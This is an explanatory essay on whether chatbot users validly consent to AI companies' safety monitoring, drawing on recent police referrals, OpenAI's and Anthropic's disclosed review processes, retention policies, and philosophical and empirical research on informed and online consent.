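# User consent to safety monitoring of AI conversations

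## How AI conversations are monitored and what users are told

In safety monitoring, AI companies automatically scan what people write to chatbots for signs of harm or misuse. Some conversations also get human review, meaning that the company's staff or contractors read them. The company acts on a few, usually by warning the user or closing the account. Occasionally it makes a referral, which means telling someone outside the company, such as the police or a relative, about what the user has written. Companies disclose these practices in privacy policies and help pages, which users accept when they open an account but seldom read. It is debatable whether that acceptance makes the monitoring legitimate, and what else could make it so.

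### A referral in Florida

According to an arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had got a new gun. Investigators cited in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) said that Anthropic's systems, which monitor for key phrases and threatening content, flagged the statements, that these were severe enough to go to a human review team, and that the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at her home, and since 30 September she has faced a felony charge of making a written threat.

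The sheriff said afterwards that the woman used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know employees could read her chats. That may be right, but the remark is second-hand, and a person can treat a chat as a diary while vaguely knowing that a company holds a copy. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) notes that the Florida statute applies only to threats made in a way that lets another person view them. If a message to a chatbot meets that condition, it is presumably because someone at the company can read it.

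Anthropic has confirmed none of this. As Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) points out, the sequence rests on the arrest report alone. Anthropic's general documentation does describe a similar arrangement, in which classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) look for policy violations in real time and people review what they find. The company also reserves the right in its privacy policy to share personal data with law enforcement where it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its page on government requests is narrower, committing the company to hand over user information only under valid legal process, except in an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. The two can be reconciled, since the privacy policy covers disclosure in general and not only government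 requests, but a user who had read only the page on government requests would not expect the company to volunteer a chat over a threat to property.

Anthropic has been more open about an earlier case. In August a Claude user wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, quotes a spokesperson telling a local newspaper, "This is our safeguards process working as intended." The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him as of early September. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. The magazine also quotes the company's statement in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over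 time through a person-of-interest process", so its attention to a user may not start with a single alarming message.

In a third case, a man in his forties in South Korea, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, typed on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave the message and his user details to the FBI, which passed them to the Korean police, according to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24. Officers went to his apartment on 2 December with a special unit on standby, found no explosives, judged him harmless and closed the matter on the spot. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported the story outside Korea the next day.

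Anthropic withheld the text from the police in one case and supplied it in another, and in two of the three cases the company was the target of the threat. There may be good reasons for the difference, but outsiders can't tell because, as Brinsa complains, Anthropic publishes what it may do but not who decides, how fast they decide or what threshold they apply.

### One message, from detection to appeal

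OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) gives a fuller description of the company's procedure for handling violent content in ChatGPT. It appeared about two months after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by someone whose chats OpenAI staff had flagged without telling the police. Suppose a ChatGPT user, after a bad week at work, writes that his manager is going to regret it and asks what time the building empties.

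Software scans the message before any person does. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists of forbidden terms, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. These tools analyze behavior as well as content. Separately from this monitoring, ChatGPT writes its reply, and OpenAI trains it to refuse to help plan violence. The user may get an answer or a refusal, and in neither case learn whether the software has flagged the exchange.

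When automated systems flag a message, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. OpenAI's reason is that automated systems pick up signals of danger without fully capturing what a person meant. This review is sensible and protects users from false alarms, but it exposes more of their conversations to a stranger. To learn that a man was only venting, the reviewer has to read more of what he wrote, perhaps including what he said about his marriage. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

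The reviewer most likely dismisses the case or gives it a low priority. If the reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's companion page *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May, also lists lesser measures such as warnings and limits on access.

OpenAI staff investigate a limited subset of cases in more depth, those that show signs of serious real-world harm, and assess the overall risk against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. OpenAI describes its criteria for notifying the police as flexible, because a person planning an attack may never type out the target, means and date. Mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases. Flexible criteria make it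 easier to identify people who have real plans, but they also make it harder for other users to know in advance which statements will lead to a police report.

OpenAI "may" notify a user of an enforcement action and the reasons for it. The user can appeal by writing to the company, which reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. A ban is easy to reverse, but little can be undone once the police have contacted someone, and neither document describes an appeal against a referral. OpenAI also doesn't promise in either document to tell users when someone has read their chat and found nothing wrong with it. The documents contain no figures for how many conversations the software flags, how many flagged conversations people read, or how often the flags are mistaken. The error rate matters for judging whether the monitoring is legitimate, because its harm falls largely on people who were never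 dangerous.

### Four reasons to look at a conversation

The example of the man and his manager illustrates one purpose of monitoring, which is to stop people from using a chatbot to hurt others. Companies look at conversations for at least three other reasons, and a justification for one may not justify the rest.

One purpose of monitoring is to help a user who is in danger. ChatGPT points people in distress to crisis lines, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert when software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Under OpenAI's rules, parents receive only the information they need to support the child's safety and cannot read the conversations. In April, OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults name someone to alert. Because this monitoring is meant to protect the user being monitored, the user's own wishes matter in a way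 that a would-be attacker's do not.

Another reason for monitoring is to check how the AI itself behaves. TechSpot describes contractors who see the prompts, uploaded photos and results from the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot. Some of the material is sexual, disturbing or possibly illegal, but the contractors' job is to judge whether the output is accurate, not to flag users. Even though users aren't suspected of anything, what matters most to them may be that a stranger is looking at their photos.

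Companies also study usage in aggregate, for instance to learn how many people ask about medication or at what point in a conversation they give up. This doesn't require identifying individual users, and often doesn't require anyone to read the conversations. But software still has to process them, and some users might object to that if they were asked.

Whether it makes sense to ask users for consent depends on which of the four purposes the monitoring serves. Asking permission makes little sense as a defense against someone planning a shooting, who would say no. It makes sense for quality checks, where a company could use conversations from people who had agreed to share them. But a company can use one conversation for all four purposes, and the documents users accept tend not to distinguish between them. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis, of Université Grenoble Alpes, recommends that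 companies give users separate controls for analytics, safety and training (the use of chats to improve future models). Without separate controls, a person willing to accept a scan for bomb threats can't accept only that.

### What five companies disclose

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of what companies tell their users. Christakis collected the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek between 1 and 23 February 2026. The study covers what the companies publish and does not audit what they do. It is limited to ordinary consumer accounts, which hundreds of millions of people use every day.

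All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google warns of this prominently in the chat interface, where it advises Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Users of the other four have to learn this from the companies' documents, and Christakis observes that the details that matter most in practice tend to be in help pages, not the privacy policy. Companies generally keep temporary or "incognito" chats out of the user's history and out of training, but they still store them for a short time and allow access to them for security and to prevent abuse.

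How long the records are kept depends on what has happened to the conversation. The periods below come from the study and from the summary its author, Christakis, gives in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*.

| Record | How long a company may hold it |
|---|---|
| Chat at one provider, user has declined training | 30 days |
| Chat at the same provider, user has accepted training | Five years, unless the user deletes it |
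| Chat that a person has reviewed | Up to three years after the user deletes it |
| Content that one provider's safety systems have flagged | Up to two years |
| Safety scores for that flagged content | Up to seven years |

The last two rows cover safety scores and reviewed chats. A safety score is a number that a classifier assigns to a conversation, and it can be kept for five years after the text is deleted. A user who wanted to dispute the score during that time would no longer have the text, which is the best evidence. Pressing "delete" also has no immediate effect on a copy that a reviewer has already handled, contrary to what many people would expect.

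Some of the documents have changed since Christakis collected them in February. OpenAI published its account of referrals in April and revised its moderation page in May, so its users can now learn much more about the process. Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 10 September, sixteen days before the messages in Florida, so the woman may well have opened her account under an earlier policy. The added disclosure helps users who look for it. After the arrest, though, the Florida sheriff said that "you are never truly anonymous", and for many users that may have been the clearest statement on the subject this year.

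### Who has agreed, and to what

Monitoring also affects some people who were never shown any terms. Christakis gives the example of a user who confides weeks of headaches and nausea, and adds that he has not told his wife because she is already worried about her mother's diagnosis. A reviewer who opened that chat would learn about the health of two families. The wife and her mother have not agreed to this, and the husband can hardly consent for them. People whom a user threatens have not seen the terms either, though they have the strongest interest in the company monitoring the conversation.

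Other people use a model without dealing with the company that made it. A bank or a homework app may run its assistant on a model rented from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The bank's customer accepts the bank's terms and may not know whose model is answering. Contracts between businesses and developers typically include stronger protections than consumer accounts do, as Christakis notes, but the two companies negotiate them without the user.

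A notice is any statement that tells users what a company does with their conversations, such as a privacy policy or a line on the screen. Consent is a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a landlord who reads a lodger's letters wrongs the lodger unless the lodger has agreed to it. A note in the hallway announcing that the landlord reads letters is a notice, but the lodger does not consent by walking past it every morning. Authorization is broader than consent and includes anything that makes monitoring legitimate, such as the user's consent or a law.

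Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, a company needs one of six listed grounds for any use of personal data. Consent is one of them, so a company can scan conversations without consent if another ground applies. For the scanning to be lawful, the company must also treat people fairly, be open about what it does, and use and keep no more data than its purpose requires. It must meet a further condition for sensitive data, such as details of someone's health. People in the chats may still have a fair complaint even if the company follows all of these rules.

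Most users accept the terms without reading them. One view is that they have still agreed to everything in the terms, because they had the chance to read them before accepting. Another is that they have agreed to nothing, because people cannot consent to what they do not know about. A middle position is that they have agreed only to what they could reasonably have expected. They might well have expected software to scan for bomb threats, but perhaps not a contractor to read about a mother-in-law's illness or a deputy to come to their home.

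## What makes consent valid

Heidi Hurd, a philosopher and law professor, called consent "moral magic" and gave the example that it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) uses her example to explain how much power companies gain when users agree to their terms. If a user's consent to safety monitoring is defective, the company needs some other authorization.

Medical ethicists have studied the conditions for valid consent closely, because doctors and researchers cut, inject and drug people, which is assault without permission. On the usual account, the person asking for consent must disclose what they propose to do. The person giving it must understand enough of the proposal, be competent to decide, choose voluntarily, and do something that counts as agreeing. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people consent to an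 act "under a certain description", so their consent doesn't cover whatever the other party later has in mind. They can normally withdraw their consent.

### The sign-up click

Suppose a woman opens a chatbot account to get help with cover letters. A line next to the sign-up button states that by continuing she accepts the terms and the privacy policy, with a link to each. She clicks the button without opening the links.

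The company's documents disclose something, but whether they disclose enough depends on what disclosure is for. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, adapts an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. The officials can't justify themselves just by pointing out that the pedestrian chose to walk there. It also matters whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to limit the danger and publicized the risk. Dougherty's general principle is that if you have a duty to help someone decide, and they choose as they do because you neglected that duty, you can't use their choice to justify what you did to them. By that standard, Google's warning in the Gemini chat window counts for more than a paragraph about human review on a help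 page.

Clicking "agree" is more voluntary than critics of online consent tend to acknowledge. On a common approach to coercion, which Dougherty traces to Robert Nozick, a proposal is coercive if refusing it leaves a person below some baseline, such as the position she would be in if everyone fulfilled their duties to her. A woman who refuses a chatbot's terms and writes her own cover letters is not below that baseline. She has less of a choice if her employer expects her to use a chatbot. She also can't rule out human review by switching among the five companies Christakis studied, since all of them reserve the right to it. She could run a model on her own computer, but that takes some skill and a decent machine.

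It is less clear that she has agreed. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, imagine a doctor who asks a patient whether she may draw his blood. He thinks she is asking about traffic on the highway and says yes. He has given no consent to the blood draw, not even invalid consent. The woman with the cover letters correctly thinks she is opening an account. Most adults know that buttons like this one have terms attached, so she has probably agreed to something, but she may not have noticed anyone asking for permission to read her mail.

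Millum and Bromwich argue that the scope of consent depends on context and shared expectations as well as the words used. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to give a small tube of it. A nurse who took two pints and claimed the patient had agreed would be deliberately misreading him. Similarly, agreeing to let a company use data "to keep our services safe" plausibly covers software that looks for requests to write malware. It probably does not cover a call to the sheriff, unless the company has made plain that it makes such calls. Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, take a related approach to contract law, using the shared meaning of an exchange to separate the parts of a privacy policy that bind users from mere boilerplate.

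Clicking to accept a chatbot's terms falls furthest short of valid consent on the right to withdraw. A user can close her account, but she can't keep it and opt out of monitoring, and the company may keep flagged content for years after she leaves. By contrast, under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code, participants in medical research may withdraw at any time without reprisal. A chatbot company can hardly offer the same right, since would-be attackers would opt out. But if the company keeps monitoring people who have said no, it can't justify the monitoring by their consent.

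### How much a user has to understand

The dispute over whether valid consent requires understanding began in medicine, where many patients who agreed to take part in research turned out to misunderstand it. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. In it, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment on trial had already been proven the best for their cancer, and 64% did not recognize that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. If valid consent requires people to understand such things, researchers have been experimenting on many people without valid consent.

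Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp accept a standard that high. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) treats consent as autonomous authorization, which takes more than going along with the doctor. The patient must substantially understand the procedure, including its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. The woman who ignored the links doesn't meet this standard. On Dougherty's reading, though, the understanding doesn't have to come from the person who asks for consent. Someone who followed the news of the Florida arrest could therefore give valid consent without opening a privacy policy. Opening the policy wouldn't be enough if the user couldn't understand it.

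Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent depends on successful communication. One party has to convey what is at stake and the other has to understand it, so a policy that a user hasn't read doesn't secure that user's consent. They also see value in disclosure that a patient doesn't understand, because the patient can reasonably infer that the doctor isn't hiding anything, and third parties gain some assurance as well. Chatbot companies' policies provide this kind of assurance when researchers such as Christakis read them on everyone else's behalf, which helps users but doesn't amount to their consent.

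Millum and Bromwich think people can give valid consent without understanding everything that others must disclose to them. They compare two trials of a drug with risks A, B and C. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B, tells a volunteer about both, and warns that there may be others. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but doesn't mention it. Both volunteers understand the same facts, but only the first gives valid consent, because the second researcher controlled the volunteer's decision by withholding a risk. On this view, the point of disclosure is to avoid that kind of control. A person who asks for consent must disclose what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear.

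A chatbot company that has never measured how often its classifiers flag harmless people is like the first researcher, or perhaps a negligent one, while a company that has measured this and publishes nothing is closer to the second. That company could reply that users don't expect a sign-up page to include error rates. This is probably true, and it might be enough to excuse the company under Millum and Bromwich's test.

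They require much less understanding. The person must understand that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act it would permit. She doesn't need to know the act's risks or purpose. For example, you can lend a friend your car for an hour without knowing why she wants it. But the last requirement can still rule out consent from users who don't read a company's terms. A user can agree to human review without knowing how long the company keeps the transcript, but not if she has no idea that people read chats, because then she doesn't know what act she is permitting.

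Dougherty's position falls between these. He accepts that people can be responsible for their own ignorance, and his example is ticking a box to say we have read the terms when everyone knows we haven't. If the company met its duty to disclose, the terms were of reasonable length and the user chose not to read them, she can't later complain that nobody told her.

But Dougherty holds that some ignorance invalidates consent even when nobody is to blame for it. Suppose a medic finds a refugee trapped in a collapsed shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers carries a 10% risk that the shelter falls in first, but would otherwise allow a safe rescue. The two share no language, so the medic can only mime the option of moving, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. Although the medic has conveyed all that gestures can, this isn't valid consent, because the refugee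 doesn't know about the danger or the alternatives. The medic may still act, but has to go by the refugee's best interests. On this view, a person has to know roughly how large the major risks are, but not their exact nature. A user would know enough if she realized that writing something alarming might get her into serious trouble, even if she couldn't say whether that would be a ban or a visit from the police.

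Dougherty also makes an allowance for people who are innocently unaware that the other party hasn't understood. Chatbot companies would struggle to claim this allowance because, as Solove points out, a website can easily tell whether a particular person opened the privacy page and how long they stayed on it.

On all four accounts, therefore, a user who has no idea that anyone might read her chats hasn't consented to human review, however easy it would have been to find out. The accounts differ over a user who knows that someone might read them but never looked up the details. Millum and Bromwich would count her consent as valid if the company had disclosed the details fairly. Dougherty's answer would depend on how long the terms were and whether she had missed anything serious, and Faden and Beauchamp's would depend on what she understood of the risks. The practical question is then how many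 users know that someone might read their chats, which surveys can measure.

### Agreement by staying

A company might instead argue that the woman may have agreed to monitoring by using the chatbot every day since she clicked to sign up.

The argument is old in political philosophy. To explain why people who had never promised to obey a government should obey it, John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway". David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to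 leap into the sea to leave.

Hume's argument shows that staying isn't always consent, but silence sometimes plainly is. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks for objections. The board members agree by saying nothing. Simmons argues that their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it. They also have a definite period in which to object, and they know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting is reasonably easy and won't have extremely harmful consequences for them.

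Ordinary use of a chatbot is not valid consent to monitoring. Someone who opens the app to ask about a recipe doesn't know that her use is being taken as consent, and she has no set period in which to object. She can object only by leaving, which is easy but doesn't show what she objects to.

The companies have a stronger case on the consequences of leaving. Unlike the passenger in Hume's example, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, most users chose to sign up and can leave without serious harm. But companies can change the terms after users join. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally, and many platforms disclaim any duty to tell users when they do. If a user agreed in 2024 to a policy that didn't mention the police, continuing to use the service doesn't by itself count as agreeing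 to a later policy that does.

A company could meet Simmons's conditions. It could show each user a message stating that from 1 March its staff may read flagged chats, allow a month for objections and provide a button for making them. Silence after that could count as consent, at least from people who had seen the message. It would be harder to decide how to treat users who object, because scanning their chats anyway would show that the company had not really asked for their consent.

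Simmons also thinks that Locke confused consenting to an arrangement with benefiting from it. People who benefit from a shared arrangement may owe something in return, so a user who likes that a chatbot doesn't help arsonists might fairly have to accept some scanning. But this argument rests on fairness, and it would apply even if she had expressly refused consent.

### Whether online consent can work at all

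Many privacy scholars think these problems have causes beyond badly designed sign-up pages. Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the approach in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. He thinks this approach fails even when companies are honest and users are careful.

Thousands of organizations handle a person's data, and nobody could give each request for consent the thought it needs. People also lack the facts. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and writes that he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risks of dealing with most companies, he would have to talk at length with their privacy officers, question their engineers, and review their algorithms and the data behind them. Changing the number of choices doesn't help either, because a single button makes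 people accept everything or nothing, and separate settings for every purpose confuse them.

Improving notices is difficult because of what Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called a "transparency paradox" in *Big Data's End Run Around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), which Solove quotes. A notice short enough to read leaves out what matters, while one detailed enough for an informed decision would "overwhelm even savvy users" because the practices keep changing. For example, "Software and sometimes people check chats for signs of danger" is short, clear and true, but it gives users no idea of what will get them reported. A full explanation would have to cover the classifiers, the reviewers' criteria, the retention periods and the emergency exceptions. It would also give some help to people trying to evade the monitoring.

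Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, sort defective consent into unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. Incapacitated consent is the defect most peculiar to chatbots, because some monitoring aims to protect teenagers and users in crisis, whose capacity to consent is most in doubt. An adult who signed up while well may have consented to monitoring during a later crisis, much as a patient can leave instructions in advance, but only if she knew at the time that she was agreeing to this.

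Richards and Hartzog also argue that digital consent works best when requests are infrequent, people can vividly imagine the potential harm, and they have reason to take each request seriously. Chatbots meet these conditions fairly well. Many people use only one or two, so a company could ask for consent once a year without overwhelming them. People can also picture a sheriff's deputy coming to their door much more easily than the resale of their browsing data to an advertiser. Solove's argument from scale, which is strong against cookie banners, is weaker here. His argument from ignorance remains strong, since a woman who signs up for help with cover letters can't foresee that two years later she will be telling the chatbot about her marriage.

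Solove still sees a role for consent in the law. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he had already warned that the obvious alternative, letting the state decide for people, denies them choice even more directly. *Murky Consent* proposes that the law recognize most privacy consent as largely fictional and limit its power accordingly. A click would give a company a weak license to use data, always open to challenge. The company would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, be loyal to the user and avoid unreasonable risk.

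Solove's approach is attractive for monitoring because it gives a user's click some weight, but not much. It would probably permit automated scanning, which many users half expect. Reporting a user to the police is harder to reconcile with a duty of loyalty to that user. One might also object that if scanning is acceptable because it is expected, loyal and safe, it isn't obvious what the click adds. Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, goes further than Solove and argues that platforms lack the conditions that give consent its moral force.

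Hartzog and Solove (2026) argue in *Privacy as Contract* that contract law does not easily solve the problem because it depends too heavily on the same model of individual control. The problem extends beyond technology. Levinson and Pozen (2026) find in *Disconsents* that American law in general has come to rely more on consent even as doubts about it have grown.

### The comparison with surgery

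One could object that people validly consent to things they barely understand. A patient having her gallbladder removed may be unable to describe the operation or explain how the anesthetic works, but her consent still means that the surgeon isn't assaulting her. By this reasoning, a user doesn't need to understand classifiers to consent to monitoring.

Users can validly consent to monitoring without knowing how the software works or what score triggers a review, just as a patient can consent to surgery without knowing how it is done. But the patient knows that a surgeon will cut her open, while a user may not know whether anyone will read her chats.

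The surgeon also has duties that don't depend on the patient's diligence. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who is about to have researchers implant a device in his brain to treat his epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains, skims the form and asks nothing. He may know just enough for valid consent, since he realizes that surgeons will open his skull. Even so, it seems wrong to go ahead, which Millum and Bromwich explain by a professional duty to promote good decisions. The duty grows with what the person has at stake, and a good doctor would stop to check what Billy had understood. Almost every chatbot user pays as little attention as Billy when signing up. Most have little at stake, because no one will ever read their chats, and an elaborate check would be absurd. But a few risk arrest, and a surgeon would be expected to mention a complication that serious even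 if it were rare.

Consent to monitoring differs most from consent to surgery in whose interests the procedure serves. A surgeon operates for the patient's benefit, which is partly why patients can reasonably leave the details to someone else. Monitoring for self-harm is similar, but monitoring for threats protects other people, sometimes against the user's interests. A user has less reason to trust the details to a company that may report her to the authorities. A closer parallel is a therapist who explains at the first session that what the client says is confidential unless someone is in danger. The explanation takes about a minute and covers what a client would most want to know.

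Medicine isn't always a good model either. Millum and Bromwich complain that research consent forms have come to look like online terms and conditions, with dense legal language in small type. People have learned to sign such documents without much thought, so the format suggests that no real decision is needed.

### What people count as consent

Philosophers' standards for consent may be stricter than other people's. Most theorists hold that a serious deception defeats consent. In *Commonsense Consent*, the legal scholar and psychologist Roseanna Sommers (2020) gave laypeople short scenarios in which someone agrees to something because of a lie. Across more than two dozen scenarios, most judged that the deceived person had consented.

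Not every lie had this effect. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) considers the hypothesis that people see a lie about the essence of an act as defeating consent, and a lie about something collateral as compatible with it. If so, a company that misled users about how long it keeps chats would probably be lying about something collateral. A company that promised only software would see the chats, and then let contractors read them, might be lying about the essence. That depends on whether people think a stranger reading their words is a different act from a program scanning them, or the same act done more thoroughly. Nobody seems to have asked chatbot users about this in an experiment of this kind.

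*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) found that laypeople tie valid consent to having the capacity for autonomous decisions, whether or not the person uses it. Many people would presumably say, then, that a competent adult who accepts the terms without reading them has consented. But in the same research, whether a decision was actually autonomous did appear to affect how wrong people thought the resulting act was. Someone can therefore think that a user agreed to the terms and that the company still treated her badly.

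These studies concern how observers judge consent, while Sommers and the psychologist Vanessa Bohns studied the experience of being asked for it. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019) reports two laboratory studies in which an experimenter asked 209 people to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search. According to EFF, a digital rights group, 97% complied in one study and 90% in the other. The researchers asked other people, who did not face the request, whether a reasonable person would agree to it. In one group 86% predicted a refusal, and in the other 88% did, according to Criminal Legal News' *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches*.

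Reading people a statement of their rights beforehand had only a limited effect, according to the summary of the work in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Roseanna Sommers*. A follow-up, *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), found that outsiders still underestimated how many people would say yes when the kind of search, the consequences and the mix of participants were different.

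The studies were about police searches, and a sign-up page exerts much less pressure than a person waiting for your phone. A user can close the tab without offending anyone, so the studies are weak evidence that people click "agree" under duress. They give better reason to doubt that a high rate of agreement shows willingness, since nearly everyone in the laboratory agreed to something that outsiders thought a reasonable person would refuse. They also give reason to doubt that a line such as "you are free to decline" makes the choice free. The people who design consent screens are outsiders too, and they may well overestimate how free a new user feels to say no.

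## Whether users read and understand the terms

### How many people open them

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American internet user would need about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every site they visited once. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They then multiplied that time by the estimated 1,462 different sites a user visited each year.

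In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) examined the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. One or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part of it.

A shopper might skip a license because nothing on the page draws attention to it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) tested a more prominent request for consent. They invited 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The sign-up page let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which was nearly 8,000 words long. The average time spent on the terms of service, which had more than 4,000 words, was 51 seconds. Reading both documents properly would have taken about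 45 minutes.

NameDrop's terms allowed the company to pass users' data to employers and to the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all the students accepted, and 98% missed these clauses. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch counted students as having missed a clause if they didn't mention it when asked about concerns, so a few may have noticed the first-born clause and taken it for a joke. Students may also trust a site that researchers at their own university have sent them to. But the clause about the security agency wasn't a joke, and it resembles the right that chatbot companies reserve to pass conversations to the authorities.

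Chatbot users report reading more than these studies suggest. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who use chatbots at least monthly, and 23.7% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. The researchers are cautious about this figure, citing an earlier British study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to a privacy policy. They suggest that some of their participants were thinking of help pages or short summaries. Over 70% of participants had a degree, which may also have raised the figure.

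### What people think the words allow

The law professors Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler tested whether the wording of the terms would make any difference to people who read them. Courts had treated the wording as decisive. One federal judge ruled that Google's terms were too vague to show that Gmail users had agreed to have their email scanned for advertising, but a year later found Yahoo's more explicit terms sufficient.

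For *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (2016), Strahilevitz and Kugler showed a large, nationally representative sample of Americans short passages based on the policies of Facebook, Google and Yahoo. The practices included facial recognition in photos and automated scanning of email. Some participants, chosen at random, saw vague language, while others saw an explicit description of what the company did. All then judged how intrusive the practice was and whether people who accepted the policy had allowed it.

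Participants who saw the vague passage were about as likely as the others to think that users had authorized automated email scanning. They thought so even though they disliked the scanning, rating its intrusiveness above seven on a ten-point scale. Only about a third would have paid anything for a version of Gmail without it, and the median offer among those was $15 a year.

These results partly support chatbot companies' claim that users consent to monitoring. Most people who read that a company uses their chats "to keep our services safe" would probably take that as permission for automated scanning. But Strahilevitz and Kugler didn't ask about employees reading the email or calling the police, and people may be less willing to treat vague language as permission when the stakes are higher. Resignation could also explain these answers, since someone who believes that companies do as they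 please will see permission in almost any wording. The $15 figure is even harder to apply to chatbots. Safety monitoring can lead to an arrest, while scanning email to choose advertisements did not, and a person may refuse to pay for privacy because she thinks she shouldn't have to.

Most chatbot users see only the words "privacy policy" at the bottom of the page, and people who don't read the policy tend to assume that it restricts the company more than it does. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) analyzed national surveys from between 2003 and 2015, in which more than half of Americans wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information without permission. A person who reads one vague sentence of the policy may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the company can do nearly anything.

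### What a chatbot user would have to read

Chatbot companies spread their terms over several documents. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) collected these documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2025. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to others that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to catch anything that users see only there. They found 28 documents, including six from OpenAI: its privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages.

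King and colleagues found, as Christakis did, that the main policy often lacks the information a user is looking for. In nearly every case, subsidiary pages described practices that the main policy left out, and these pages often covered whether people review what users write. King and colleagues focused mainly on training, but their finding matters at least as much for monitoring, because a user looking for the rules on reports to the police may not know which page to open.

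Some of the language is also too vague to be informative. Meta keeps information for "as long as we need it" to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own and others' interests. Even users who understand this wording can't tell from it when their chats will be deleted.

Other rules are clear enough once found, but few people would guess them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, point out that a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training can undo that choice for a whole conversation by giving one answer a thumbs up or down. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to ten years if the user has rated it. Mireshghallah and Li also describe a May 2025 court order, in a lawsuit by The New York Times, that required OpenAI to preserve chats its users had deleted. Users who had carefully read OpenAI's deletion rules the month before would have been wrong about what would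 happen to their chats.

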